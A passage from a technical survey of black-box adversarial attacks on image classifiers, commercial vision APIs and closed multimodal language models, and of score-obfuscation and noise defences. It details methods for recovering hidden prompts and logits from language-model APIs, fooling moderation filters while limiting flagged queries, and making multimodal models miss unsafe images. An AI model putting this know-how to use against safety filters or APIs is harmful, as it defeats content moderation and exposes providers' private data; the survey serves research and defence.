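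The tests used open models. With log-probabilities from up to 64 generated tokens, the method reconstructed 51.1% of held-out prompts to Llama 2 Chat word for word, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method that used log-probabilities. It recovered 60.5% of prompts from a set of coding tasks but only 13.0% from a set of conversations. On the newer Llama 3 Instruct, its best result on held-out prompts was 32.6%.

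An attacker with a token-only interface would need far more queries to recover the values. At 3.7 queries per value, recovering 4,600 values for each of 64 tokens would take about 1.1 million queries. Even without log-probabilities, an attacker can recover some prompts. An earlier method that reads only the model's text recovered 21.1% of the held-out prompts to Llama 2 Chat. Later work, including *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025), also reconstructs prompts from text, though in that paper the attacker has the model's weights.

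Even without a bias option, a short list of logits can reveal more than the model's answer. Fedzechkina and colleagues asked models that accept both images and text whether a particular object was present in an image. The logits for "yes" and "no" mostly revealed whether the object was there and how much noise the image contained. With more logits, a simple classifier could also predict details unrelated to the question, such as the size and material of a sphere. This method extracts information about the image from the visible logits but does not recover the missing ones.

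A list of 20 log-probabilities can also reveal the number format a model uses for its logits. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues looked for a constant that, added to all 20 values, turned them into numbers a given format can store. From a single API call, they could tell that GPT-4 used a 32-bit format and GPT-4o a 16-bit one.

Adding a constant to all the logits doesn't change the probabilities, but rounding can reveal the constant. In 32-bit arithmetic, the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at each power of two, such as 32. Logits of 30 and 28 give the same probabilities as 29.875 and 27.875, but with the right biases, rounding can make a different token win in each case. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) used this to recover two logits exactly in at most 52 queries, given a known range and stable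 arithmetic. Chen and Gong also tested a fuller version of the attack on three common server programs that they ran themselves. It succeeded on all 128 inputs per program, with about 118 calls per input. The attack needs very finely adjustable biases, so it would fail on a service that accepts only whole-number biases.

Researchers have also used truncated log-probabilities to optimise adversarial text.

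### Why this does not carry over to image services

Every method for recovering a full vector needs logit bias or a substitute for it. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover one without logit bias. Carlini and colleagues suggest that other settings, such as temperature, might leak logits too. A user can also estimate probabilities by sending the same prompt many times and counting the answers, but a token with a probability of one in a million would take about a million samples, on average, to appear once.

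Image classification services normally don't let users add a bias to a chosen logit. An attacker can change the pixels, but this shifts all the logits by unknown amounts, whereas a bias shifts one logit by a known amount. Low-dimensional structure in the logits may not help either. ResNet-50, for example, has a hidden width of 2,048 and 1,000 ImageNet classes, so its width doesn't confine the logit vectors to a lower-dimensional subspace. Even for a classifier with many more classes than its width, five or ten visible scores would usually be far too few to determine the others.

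If an image service let users add a bias to a class's score, truncation would give almost no protection against targeted attacks. Even at k = 2, the attacker could put a large bias on "toaster" in every query and read its score alongside that of the highest-scoring other class. A targeted full-score attack needs only those two scores, so the attack would take about as many queries as if the service returned the full prediction vector.

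## Tests on commercial services

Nearly all the success rates so far come from networks that researchers ran on their own computers. A commercial service also decodes and resizes each picture, uses its own set of classes, and often returns several overlapping labels. These differences affect how well an attack works and what counts as a success.

### A photograph of skiers

In late 2017, Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision with their method for top-k feedback. Their group, labsix, announced this in *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017) as the first targeted attack, to its knowledge, on a commercial classifier that returned only part of its scores. Earlier attacks on models hosted by Amazon, Google and Clarifai had relied on substitute models.

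Google did not publish a list of its classes, and the scores it returned seemed to be neither probabilities nor logits. The number of labels also varied from image to image. The method still works under these conditions because it needs only the target label and its score.

Ilyas and colleagues started from a photograph that Google's service already labelled "dog" and turned it into one of skiers. Google had given the original photograph of the skiers labels such as "skiing" and "ski", but not "dog". The final image looked like the skiers to a person, but Google's top label for it was "dog", at 91%. "Dog like mammal" (87%), "snow" (84%), "arctic" (70%) and five more labels followed. The nine scores add up to 634%, so they are not shares of a single total.

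The perturbation budget was ε = 0.1, twice the budget in the group's laboratory tests. The group posted the original and altered images so that readers could try them on Google's public demo. It demonstrated the attack on a worked example and gave no success rate for the service, so the result shows that the attack can work on Google Cloud Vision but not how often.

The result also shows a problem with measuring success on such services. The attack met its goal, because "dog" came first and the skiing labels were gone, but Google's service still recognised the snow, so a filter for winter scenes would still have blocked the altered picture.

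### Resizing, compression and valid pixel values

Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, argue that laboratory tests make black-box attacks look more effective than they are. Researchers typically add the adversarial change directly to the network's input array. Someone attacking a service has to upload an image file instead, which the service decodes and shrinks before the network receives it.

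The file format is one obstacle. Services such as Google Cloud Vision and Imagga accept JPEG files, and JPEG compression may discard part of the adversarial change along with other fine detail. Some attacks also produce pixel values that image files cannot store. The Bandits attack, for example, does not keep values between 0 and 255, so some of its laboratory successes may depend on images that could not be uploaded.

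Resizing is harder to deal with. An attacker who adds the change after resizing implicitly assumes they know the network's input size, and has far fewer values to search. Suppose a service shrinks a photograph of 1,200 by 900 pixels to 299 by 299 using plain bilinear interpolation, which computes each new pixel from four neighbouring old ones. The result depends on at most 4 × 299² = 357,604 of the 1,080,000 original pixels. Changing any of the others has no effect, so an attacker who estimates the gradient at those pixels will measure zero.

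Wu and colleagues find these shortcuts in SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits, and in newer work, including the label-only attack by Park and colleagues. They attribute the shortcuts partly to convenience, because the software that researchers use to run networks accepts fractional and negative pixel values and expects images that are already the right size. Testing on a real service is also slow and expensive. Google charges about $1 per 1,000 requests, so an experiment with 1,000 images and 1,000 queries per image would cost about $1,000. A local network can answer more than 100 queries per second, while a service typically takes half a second to two seconds per query. The 2018 top-score attack needed a median of 49,624 queries, which would take 7 to 28 hours on a service if the attacker sent them one at a time.

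Wu and colleagues measured the effect by running SimBA, Square Attack and Bandits on 1,000 images, one from each ImageNet class. The attacks were untargeted, with ε = 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries per image. Square Attack succeeded less often and needed more queries when the images passed through a service's whole pipeline than when they went directly to the network. Bandits also did much worse, because it estimated gradients poorly before resizing. SimBA succeeded on only about 5% of images in both conditions.

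The SimBA result is weak evidence about pipelines because the test suited the attack badly. If every step changed a single value by the full 0.05, 1,000 successful steps would produce a change with an l2 norm of only 0.05 × √1000, or about 1.6, while the budget would have allowed about 25.9 for an image of 299 by 299 pixels. Guo and colleagues, who reported 98.6% success for SimBA, used larger steps and set no fixed limit on the change.

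The paper calls its targets "cloud APIs" but does not name a commercial service among them. The results probably come from DeepAPI, an open-source classification service that its authors built around VGG-16, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. If so, they measure how much a realistic pipeline weakens attacks on familiar networks, not how robust Google's or Amazon's models are. DeepAPI can also return only labels, or only the top 1, 3, 5 or 10 classes, so it could be used to measure the effect of truncation, but the published comparison is only between local models and the service.

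An attacker can adapt to some of these obstacles. They choose the file they upload, so they can shrink the picture before adding any changes, which will then survive better. They can also use coarser patterns. Square Attack begins with stripes one pixel wide, and shrinking a large photograph blends neighbouring stripes, which often have opposite signs. Wider stripes would lose less. The drop that Wu and colleagues measured therefore applies to unmodified attacks.

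### Label-only attacks on four services

Images that researchers send to a real commercial service go through all of its processing, so such tests avoid the main objection. Liu and colleagues ran DPAttack, their label-only attack from 2026, on image labelling services from Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu. Because of the cost, they compared it only with ADBA, the strongest of the earlier attacks in their laboratory tests. The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets:

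| Service | ADBA, ε = 0.05 | DPAttack, ε = 0.05 | ADBA, ε = 0.1 | DPAttack, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% (105) | 100% (20) | 99% (70) | 100% (16) |
| Google | 53% (28) | 100% (19) | 68% (26) | 100% (16) |
| Tencent | 33% (26) | 75% (20) | 56% (35) | 97% (16) |
| Baidu | 65% (26) | 90% (20) | 80% (27) | 99% (16) |

These figures are for the version of DPAttack that chooses its block size separately for each image. A version with a fixed block size needed slightly fewer queries on Tencent's service at ε = 0.05 (15 on average) but succeeded on only 67% of images. At Google's price, 20 queries cost about two cents. The attack uses only the label, so hiding the services' scores would not have hindered it.

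The samples in the commercial tests were probably small. Liu and colleagues used 200 images in their laboratory tests, and many of those success rates end in half a percent. The rates for the commercial services are all whole numbers, which suggests 100 images per service. If so, the 75% rate on Tencent's service has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The query limit also seems to have been low on at least three of the services, since ADBA's successful attacks there averaged only 26 to 35 queries. Some of ADBA's failures may be attacks that ran out of queries.

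It is also odd that the services look easier to fool than a standard laboratory network. Within 50 queries at ε = 0.05, DPAttack succeeded on 55% of images against ResNet-50, but on Google's service it succeeded on every image, with an average of 19 queries. DPAttack uses about 15 queries per image to choose its block size before it starts searching. With averages of 16 queries at ε = 0.1, most attacks must have succeeded almost as soon as the search began.

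The most likely explanation is that a changed label is weaker evidence of a mistake on a commercial service than in laboratory tests. In laboratory tests, researchers normally count only one ImageNet class as correct for each picture. A commercial service may return "dog", "mammal" and "snout" for the same picture with nearly equal scores. If a little noise raises the score for "mammal" above the score for "dog", the first label has changed, but the service hasn't made a mistake that matters. Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the predicted label differs from the original one. Adding random noise of the same size to the same pictures would show how many of these changes happen without an attack.

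An attacker trying to get past a filter may need to limit flagged queries more than total queries. *Evading Black-box Classifiers* (2023) points out that a filter's operator notices mainly the queries that the filter flags as bad, and these can lead to a ban. The paper redesigned several label-only attacks to send fewer flagged queries but more unflagged ones. In laboratory tests, its version of RayS reduced flagged queries by a factor of 2.1 to 2.5 and made 2.1 to 3.4 times as many unflagged ones. On a commercial detector of sexual images, it evaded detection with 2.2 times fewer flagged queries than the original RayS. The problem of overlapping labels doesn't arise with this detector because it makes a yes-or-no decision.

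### Transfer to image recognition services

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran the largest study of transfer to commercial services, *Transfer Attacks Revisited*. They tested 180 combinations of substitute model, training method and attack algorithm. With each combination, they altered the same 200 pictures, which gave 36,000 adversarial examples for object recognition and another 36,000 for gender classification. They sent these to Google, Amazon, Baidu and Alibaba, although Google did not offer gender classification.

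Mao and colleagues had to define success carefully. Amazon's service, for example, labelled a picture of a baseball "sports" at 91.7%, "sphere" at 86.7% and "baseball" at 78.9%. All three are reasonable, but the ImageNet label, "baseball", has the lowest score. They therefore went through each service's labels for the original pictures by hand and listed those that fitted each of their ten object classes. They ignored labels that scored below 50% for Google and Amazon and below 10% for Baidu and Alibaba.

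An altered picture counted as misclassified if no label for its true class remained above the threshold. It counted as matched if the service returned a label for the wrong class that the substitute had predicted. Both can be false, and a picture can also be matched without being misclassified, if the true and the wrong label both appear. The table gives the averages over all settings with ResNet substitutes:

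| Service | True class missing | Substitute's wrong class present |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

The services got gender wrong in 2.8% to 11.7% of altered pictures, depending on the service and on whether the picture showed a man or a woman. Mao and colleagues advise against ranking the providers by these numbers, since the results depend on ten classes, a handmade list of labels and different thresholds. The services might also have made some of the errors without an attack.

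These averages describe an attacker who picks a setting at random, but the choice of algorithm made a large difference. The single gradient sign step raised the misclassification rate by 7.3 percentage points over the study's baseline method, to about 30% on Google, while Carlini and Wagner's attack, which looks for the smallest change, lowered it by 4.7 points. For objects, substitute networks with 18, 34 and 50 layers differed by only about 0.2 points on average, so the advantage of simple substitutes that Demontis and colleagues found on small models did not appear here.

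Newer transfer methods have far higher success rates, though later papers often define success more loosely. *StyLess* (2023) altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures using a single ResNet-50 and changed Google's first label for 85.2% of them, compared with 75.6% for the method it built on. If an attack changed Google's labels for a photograph from "snow", "winter" and "skiing" to "winter", "snow" and "skiing", *StyLess* would count it as a success, but Mao and colleagues would not if the labels kept high scores. The difference between 85.2% and 23.2% therefore reflects better attacks, substitutes trained on more classes and a looser rule, in unknown proportions.

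*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) tested its attack on Baidu's service, which recognises more than 100,000 categories. Under the looser of two rules, an attack succeeded if the correct label no longer came first. Under the stricter rule, the label had to be missing from the top five. The attack beat its rivals by at least 5% under both rules, but the test used only 60 images, so a difference of 5 percentage points is just three images and could easily be due to chance.

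*S4ST* (2024) reports the most informative test of targeted transfer, which tried five target labels on each of 100 images against services from Google, Microsoft and Baidu. An attack counted as a success if the service's list of labels included the target or one of a few equivalents fixed in advance. On average, 69.6% of attacks succeeded with one ResNet-50 as the substitute, and 91.7% succeeded with several substitutes. Baidu gave none of the unaltered images a target label, so the successes there came from the attack rather than from the lenient scoring rule.

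In 2016, only 18% of targeted examples by Liu, Chen and colleagues transferred to Clarifai's service. The rules and services differ, but targeted transfer to commercial classifiers has become much more reliable. *S4ST* counts an attack as successful even if the original labels stay in the list, so 91.7% is the rate at which an attacker can add a false label, and the rate for hiding a true one may be lower.

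### Closed multimodal models

Many people now analyse images with multimodal language models, which answer questions about a picture in ordinary text. The companies that run the leading models keep the weights secret, and an attacker who sends a picture gets back only a description or an answer, with no class scores.

Transfer attacks on these models use publicly available image encoders as substitutes. An encoder such as CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers that represents its content. The attacker picks a source picture x and a target picture x_t, then looks for a small change that makes the source resemble the target to several encoders at once:

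maximise (1/M) · Σᵢ sim(Eᵢ(x + δ), Eᵢ(x_t)), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here E₁ to E_M are the encoders, and sim measures how similar two lists of numbers are. If the closed model represents pictures much as these encoders do, it will describe a photograph of skiers as, for example, a street market.

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, extend this approach in an attack named O-Attack. It compares pictures and captions in several late layers of each encoder instead of only the last one, and it randomly switches off parts of the encoders during the search. It also favours changes that work about equally well on all the substitutes. On ten commercial models, the attack succeeded on 77.1% of pictures on average with a budget of 16/255. The table shows the results for six models, along with those of MPCAttack, an earlier method:

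| Model | MPCAttack, ε = 8/255 | O-Attack, ε = 8/255 | MPCAttack, ε = 16/255 | O-Attack, ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 52.0% | 43.5% | 77.2% |
| Claude 4.6 | 10.0% | 40.0% | 76.7% | 81.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 48.0% | 53.0% | 77.6% | 80.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 54.0% | 57.0% | 66.3% | 85.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 46.0% | 59.0% | 77.7% | 83.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.0% | 25.0% | 76.2% | 79.7% |

Which model looks most robust depends on the budget and the attack. With MPCAttack, Claude 4.6 was the hardest to fool at 8/255, but at 16/255 it was much easier to fool than GPT-5.4. With O-Attack at 16/255, the success rates against all six models were within 9 percentage points of each other. Letting a model reason for longer didn't reliably help. O-Attack fooled GPT-5.5 on 64% of pictures without reasoning and on 70% with high reasoning effort.

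Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Random Starts*, tested newer models. They trained a small network, SPARK, to propose a starting change for any pair of pictures, then refined it with 300 steps of an existing attack on five encoders. These are the success rates at a budget of 16/255, with 1,000 pairs of pictures in each set:

| Pictures | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
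|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, classes used to train SPARK | 36.8% | 72.1% | 50.7% |
| ImageNet, other classes | 37.6% | 70.0% | 47.0% |
| ObjectNet | 17.3% | 49.6% | 36.1% |

The providers differ widely, and their order is the same in all three sets. OpenAI's model was also the hardest of the six in the previous table for MPCAttack at 16/255. Nie and colleagues also tested Seed 2.0, which was harder still, with MPCAttack succeeding on only 23.4% of pictures. These differences may reflect how closely each company's image encoder resembles the public ones, but the companies do not disclose enough to check. The lower rates on newer models don't prove that the models have become more robust, since Shahgir and colleagues did not test O-Attack.

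An attacker can also use a closed model's text answers to improve the attack. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026), the attacker covers random parts of the picture, asks a model to describe what is left and whether the target object is present, and tries to persuade the model that it is. The attacker then concentrates the adversarial change on the parts that most affect the answers. Examples made by questioning an open model succeeded on up to 93% of pictures against GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with no queries to the target. Questioning the target itself raised the best result to 97%. Both figures are maximums, so the attack's success on a typical model is unclear, but the target's answers seem to have added little to what a good substitute already provided.

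### When a language model decides what counts as success

Success rates for multimodal models are not directly comparable with misclassification rates, because they depend on another language model's ratings. Nie and colleagues have the attacked model write a short caption for the altered picture and another for the target picture, as do Shahgir and colleagues. A judge model then rates the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1. Nie and colleagues count scores above 0.5 as successes, while Shahgir and colleagues also count a score of exactly 0.5.

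Suppose the target picture shows a dog on a beach, and the model describes the altered photograph of skiers as "two people and a dog in the snow". The judge might score this 0.4, which counts as a failure, or 0.6, which counts as a success, whereas a classifier's predicted label either is the target class or isn't. If the judge often gives exactly 0.5, the two papers would count the same captions differently. Average scores suggest that many successes are partial. O-Attack succeeded on 81.6% of pictures against Claude 4.6, but the average similarity was only 0.693.

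This measure can also make an attack look weaker than a misclassification rate would. If the target is a dog on a beach and the model describes the skiers as a bowl of fruit, the attack fails even though the description is completely wrong. The same mistake would count as a success for an untargeted attack on a classifier. The success rates in the two tables above are therefore closer to targeted rates, with a looser definition of the target.

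Shahgir and colleagues also tested AnyAttack, an older method, on six open models. In their setup, it succeeded on only 0.4% of the ImageNet pairs, with an average similarity of 0.05. This suggests that unrelated captions rarely pass the threshold, at least with their judge and prompt.

Two other experiments by Nie and colleagues do not depend on judging how similar two captions are. In the first, O-Attack reduced six commercial models' accuracy on questions about the original pictures from 60.7% to 16.1%. In the second, models were asked whether pictures contained illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content. Averaged over the four categories, the share of unsafe pictures detected fell from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. Detecting such pictures matters to real platforms, but the experiment tested general models answering a prompt rather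 than a platform's complete moderation system, and the two models had already missed 23.7% and 34.3% of the unsafe pictures before the attack.

### What real attackers do

Researchers have found little evidence that criminals use attacks like these. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues compared academic work on adversarial machine learning with industry practice. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify a real attacker who had computed gradients to craft an adversarial example. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites this conclusion for network intrusion detection systems. Outsiders can't normally query these systems, and the features the systems measure depend on one another, so an attacker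 can't change each one freely. Simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical there.

Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, also say that very few real adversaries have used gradient-based attacks to cause harm. The usual explanation is that attackers almost always have an easier way. Someone who wants to fool an image classifier can change the brightness or contrast, try different backgrounds, or upload one picture after another until the classifier makes a mistake. Spammers who advertise pornography, for example, visibly cover or distort parts of their pictures. They have no reason to keep every pixel value within 0.05 of the original, as long as customers still understand the advertisement. In a talk announced as Robust Intelligence's *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?*, two of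 Apruzzese's co-authors described 11 tactics that phishing attackers use to evade detection.

The lack of known cases is better evidence that query attacks are rare than that transfer attacks are. A query attack sends a service hundreds or thousands of nearly identical pictures, which the operator could find later if it keeps records. A transfer attack may leave only one ordinary-looking upload, and if it succeeds, the operator may never learn that the picture was adversarial.

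Nasr and colleagues also found that an adversarial example offered an easier way to get malware past Gmail's scanners. Gmail checked attachments in stages. After a quick search for known malware, a neural network named Magika helped identify the file type and sent the file to a scanner that specialised in that type. Hiding malware from the right scanner takes a lot of work, but an attacker could instead make Magika send the file to the wrong one. Changing 13 bytes was enough to fool Magika in 90% of cases. With Google's permission, the researchers sent altered malware only to themselves and confirmed that it could get through Gmail's entire pipeline. Google has since strengthened the classifier.

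Google had published Magika as open-source software, and the version in Gmail used the same parameters, so the researchers could compute exact gradients on their own computers and did not need to query Gmail. Limiting what Gmail returned about each file would not have stopped them.

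## Defences that do more than truncate

Besides shortening the list of scores, a provider can return misleading scores, add randomness, look for suspicious series of queries, or change the model so that altered images fool it less often. Each measure disrupts a different part of an attack.

### Misleading scores under an unchanged label

Most attacks that use a model's scores keep a change to the image only if it narrows the margin, the gap between the two highest class scores. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proposed altering the scores so that the margin the attacker sees often moves in the opposite direction to the real one.

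Their defence, AAA, divides the possible logit margins into intervals of length τ, usually 6. In the linear version, a true margin L in an interval with midpoint c becomes

L′ = 2c − L

The cat photograph from the first section has a margin of 4 − 3 = 1. This lies between 0 and 6, so c is 3 and the service reports a margin of 5. If the attacker finds a change that lowers the true margin to 0.8, the reported margin rises to 5.2, so an ordinary attack discards the change. The predicted label stays the same. AAA also adjusts the scores to keep the top probability realistic, so the reported margins follow the formula only approximately.

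On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, Square Attack reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 0.09% within 2,500 queries. With linear AAA, accuracy stayed at 80.59%. The defence added about 0.15 milliseconds per image.

An attacker who suspects the reversal can look for changes that raise the reported margin. In a test with 100 queries, this lowered the accuracy of linear AAA from 81.36% to 57.31%. Chen and colleagues therefore added a version in which the reported margin rises and falls along a sine curve. That version has a similar weakness, because an attacker can switch direction whenever progress stops. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) built this rule into Square Attack and raised its success rate against the sine version from 45.80% to 81.42%. Successful attacks needed an average of 2,946 queries instead of 115.

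Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, found the same weakness and designed a mapping meant to mislead attackers in both directions. Let b be the lower end of the interval that contains L. The defence switches rapidly between two formulas as L changes:

Upper branch: L′ = b + hτ + (1 − h)(L − b)

Lower branch: L′ = b + hτ − h(L − b)

With their settings of τ = 6 and h = 0.3, it changes branch every 0.12 units of margin. The table compares its answers with those of linear AAA:

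| True margin | Reported by linear AAA | Reported by Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|
| 3.50 | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.90 |
| 2.85 | 3.15 | 0.95 |
| 2.70 | 3.30 | 3.69 |
| 2.60 | 3.40 | 1.02 |

The values in the AAA column move steadily in the wrong direction, so an attacker can follow them in reverse. Against Dashed Line Defense, an attacker who starts at 3.00 accepts the image at 2.85 and then rejects those at 2.70 and 2.60, although both are closer to a wrong label. The attacker would even accept the image at 3.50, which is further from a wrong label.

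Fu and colleagues tested four search rules on ImageNet with 2,500 queries per image. On a RegNet-Y network, the most damaging rule for each defence left accuracy at 17.5% for linear AAA, 41.5% for the sine version and 66.3% for Dashed Line Defense. The 66.3% comes from simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts changes that look worse. That rule barely works even on the undefended network, where it left accuracy at 61.5%, while ordinary Square Attack reduced it to 3.1%.

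The mapping is also reversible. Within each interval, the upper branch always reports values above b + hτ and the lower branch values below it, so anyone who knows τ and h can tell the branches apart and calculate the true margin. The protection therefore seems to depend on keeping τ and h secret. None of the four search rules reversed the mapping.

Dashtbani and colleagues' own defence, random logit scaling, multiplies all the logits by a new random positive number m for each query. With m between 0.5 and 10, the reported probability of "tabby" for the same cat photograph can be anything from 0.44 to more than 0.999, which hides the effect of a small change to the image, but the order of the classes stays the same. On ResNet-50, with up to 10,000 queries, this range of m reduced Square Attack's success rate from 100% to 59.55%.

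Averaging ten answers per image raised the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 40.48% to 55.48%. An attacker who reads exact scores may not need to average, because scaling the logits, like dividing them by a temperature, preserves the relative sizes of the gaps between them. The ratio of the "tabby"-"lynx" gap to the "tabby"-"fox" gap still falls to zero at the decision boundary. The tests that Dashtbani and colleagues describe use averaging, not these ratios.

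### How the Gradient Confusion Defense chooses its scores

The newest of these defences calculates which false scores would mislead an attacker most. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, define the true margin f as the highest probability minus the second highest, and f̃ as the same margin in the altered scores. If p is the true prediction vector and p̃ the one the service returns, the defence solves

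minimise ⟨∇ₓf, ∇ₓf̃⟩ over p̃, subject to ‖p − p̃‖₁ ≤ ξ

The angle brackets denote the inner product of the two gradients. If this product is negative, an attacker who lowers the visible margin raises the true margin. The constraint limits the sum of the changes to the probabilities, with ξ = 0.5 in the experiments.

The problem is circular, because the gradient of f̃ depends on the scores the defence has yet to choose. Javeri and colleagues assume that the altered logits respond to each pixel in the same way as the true ones. If J is the matrix of those responses, the ideal gradient of the visible margin with respect to the logits is

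v = −JᵀJ ∇_z f

The defence then looks for a prediction vector whose own gradient points as far along v as possible:

maximise ⟨∇_z f̃, v⟩ over p̃, subject to ‖p − p̃‖₁ ≤ ξ

The entries of ∇_z f̃ depend only on the returned probabilities:

| Class | Entry of the visible gradient |
|---|---|
| Highest | p̃₁(1 − p̃₁ + p̃₂) |
| Second highest | −p̃₂(1 + p̃₁ − p̃₂) |
| Any other class k | −p̃ₖ(p̃₁ − p̃₂) |

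For the cat, moving 0.1 of probability from "tabby" to "fox" changes the entry for "fox" from −0.035 to −0.057. The visible margin then responds more strongly to changes that affect "fox", and those changes may do little to bring the image closer to "lynx".

A general-purpose optimiser solves the second problem for each query. On ImageNet it adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 probabilities to save time. If the result ranks another class first, a final step restores the original label. The whole procedure adds about 15% to the time per query.

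The defence cut the success rate of Square Attack on CIFAR-10 from 99.38% to 30.71% when the attack was limited to 1,000 queries per image. The table compares it with the two older defences, using the sine version of AAA. It also includes two adaptive attacks on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, with ImageNet photographs. One averages ten model outputs per image, and the other uses the direction-switching rule of Dashtbani and colleagues.

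| Defence | CIFAR-10, ordinary attack | ImageNet, averaging | ImageNet, switching direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 43.41% | 21.94% | 40.53% |
| Random logit scaling | 47.31% | 36.19% | 23.55% |
| Gradient Confusion | 30.71% | 24.04% | 30.12% |

Javeri and colleagues take the higher of the two adaptive attacks' success rates on ImageNet as the worst case, which gives 40.53% for AAA, 36.19% for logit scaling and 30.12% for Gradient Confusion. But in their main test on the same transformer, ordinary Square Attack succeeded against Gradient Confusion on 33.83% of images, so the defence's lead over logit scaling is smaller than the comparison suggests. Gradient Confusion always gives the same answer to the same image, so averaging ten answers only wastes queries. An attack designed specifically for it might succeed more often still.

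On CIFAR-10, successful attacks on the defended model took 11 queries on average, compared with 112 without the defence. The failed attacks probably got stuck early, in which case a larger query budget would not have helped them much. The visible gradient was still useful, though, because it pointed partly in the right direction, as any gradient less than 90° from the true one does. In a sample of ten ImageNet photographs, the average angle between the two ranged from 24.5° to 84.4° per photograph.

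Honest users receive the false scores too. The defence changed the probabilities by a total of 0.58 on average, equivalent to moving 29 percentage points from one class to others. This exceeds the stated limit of 0.5, probably because the defence rescales the scores after the optimisation. AAA changed the probabilities by 0.28 and random logit scaling by 0.33.

### Attacks that ignore the scores

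All four defences return the same top label as the undefended model, apart from occasional numerical errors. A label-only attack therefore gets the same answers and succeeds after the same number of queries. Like truncation, such defences cannot make a model safer than returning only labels would, and they do not hinder transfer attacks.

An untargeted attack can do better by ignoring the scores. In Javeri and colleagues' tests, Square Attack succeeded on 47.06% of images within 1,000 queries against a ResNet-50 defended by AAA. Liu and colleagues' label-only DPAttack succeeded on 97.5% against an undefended ResNet-50 with the same limits. The two tests used different image samples, but AAA would not have changed the labels that DPAttack used.

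Three of the four papers acknowledge at least part of this limitation. Chen and colleagues say that AAA does not apply to label-only or transfer attacks, which they consider inefficient or unfeasible in practice. Dashtbani and colleagues say that logit scaling is not effective against label-only attacks, and Fu and colleagues write that their defence "neither helps nor harms" in that setting. Javeri and colleagues test only attacks that read scores, because they consider these generally stronger. That argument was more convincing when label-only attacks needed thousands of queries, but DPAttack needed an average of only 180.

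Misleading scores are more useful against targeted attacks, because targeted attacks that rely on labels alone are still slow. Chen and colleagues ran a targeted Square Attack on CIFAR-10 for 2,500 queries. After the attack, accuracy was 2.84% for the undefended network and 91.62% for the network with linear AAA. Fu and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks, as did Javeri and colleagues.

### Random inputs and unreliable labels

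Other defences add noise to the image or to the features inside the network. Unlike a change to the final scores, this noise can also alter the label.

The noise hides small changes better than large, coordinated ones. Suppose a linear model takes an image of 150,528 values and gives each a weight of size w. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each value shifts the score by about 0.01 × √150,528 × w, or 3.9w. Changing a single value by 0.2 shifts the score by 0.2w, so an attacker who compares two noisy scores will often draw the wrong conclusion. Changing every value by 0.05 in the right direction shifts the score by about 7,500w, which is too much for the noise to hide.

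This noise rarely changes the label of an image far from the decision boundary, but an image exactly on the boundary gets each label about half the time, which disrupts the binary searches of label-only attacks. An adversarial example that only just crosses the boundary may also fool the model on one query and fail on the next, so the attacker has to push the image further into the wrong class to succeed reliably.

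Noise also affects ordinary images near a decision boundary, which lowers accuracy. In Dashtbani and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, input noise of 0.01 lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and noise of 0.02 lowered it by 2.1 points. Feature noise lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points on ResNet-50, but by 2.99 points on a VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10. The 0.01 input noise reduced the success rate of Square Attack on ResNet-50 from 100% to 85.89%.

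Attackers usually counter added noise by sending the same image several times and averaging the scores, or taking a majority vote on the labels. Averaging ten answers reduces the noise by a factor of about 3.2. On CIFAR-10, it raised Square Attack's success rate from 56.76% to 82.70% against input noise of 0.01, and from 58.90% to 71.59% against feature noise. With averaging, successful attacks on the model with input noise took an average of 1,829 queries instead of 48.

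PredCoin, a defence designed specifically for label-only attacks, gives unreliable answers only where an attacker is likely to be probing. Guo, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2021), in *PredCoin*, trained a small second network to recognise such queries from the three highest probabilities. If it flags a query, the service returns the second most likely label half the time. Let φ be +1 for a label the attacker wants and −1 for any other, as in HopSkipJump. Near the boundary between two classes, the average answer to a flagged probe is then

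½ · φ + ½ · (−φ) = 0

Averaging repeated answers doesn't help an attacker against PredCoin, because near the decision boundary both labels come back equally often on either side. Images well inside a wrong class still get a steady wrong label, so the attacker can find adversarial examples, but with larger changes. On ImageNet, PredCoin raised HopSkipJump's median l2 distance after 30,000 queries from 1.02 to 8.43. The median l-infinity distance rose from 0.007 to 0.137, well above the usual budget of 0.05.

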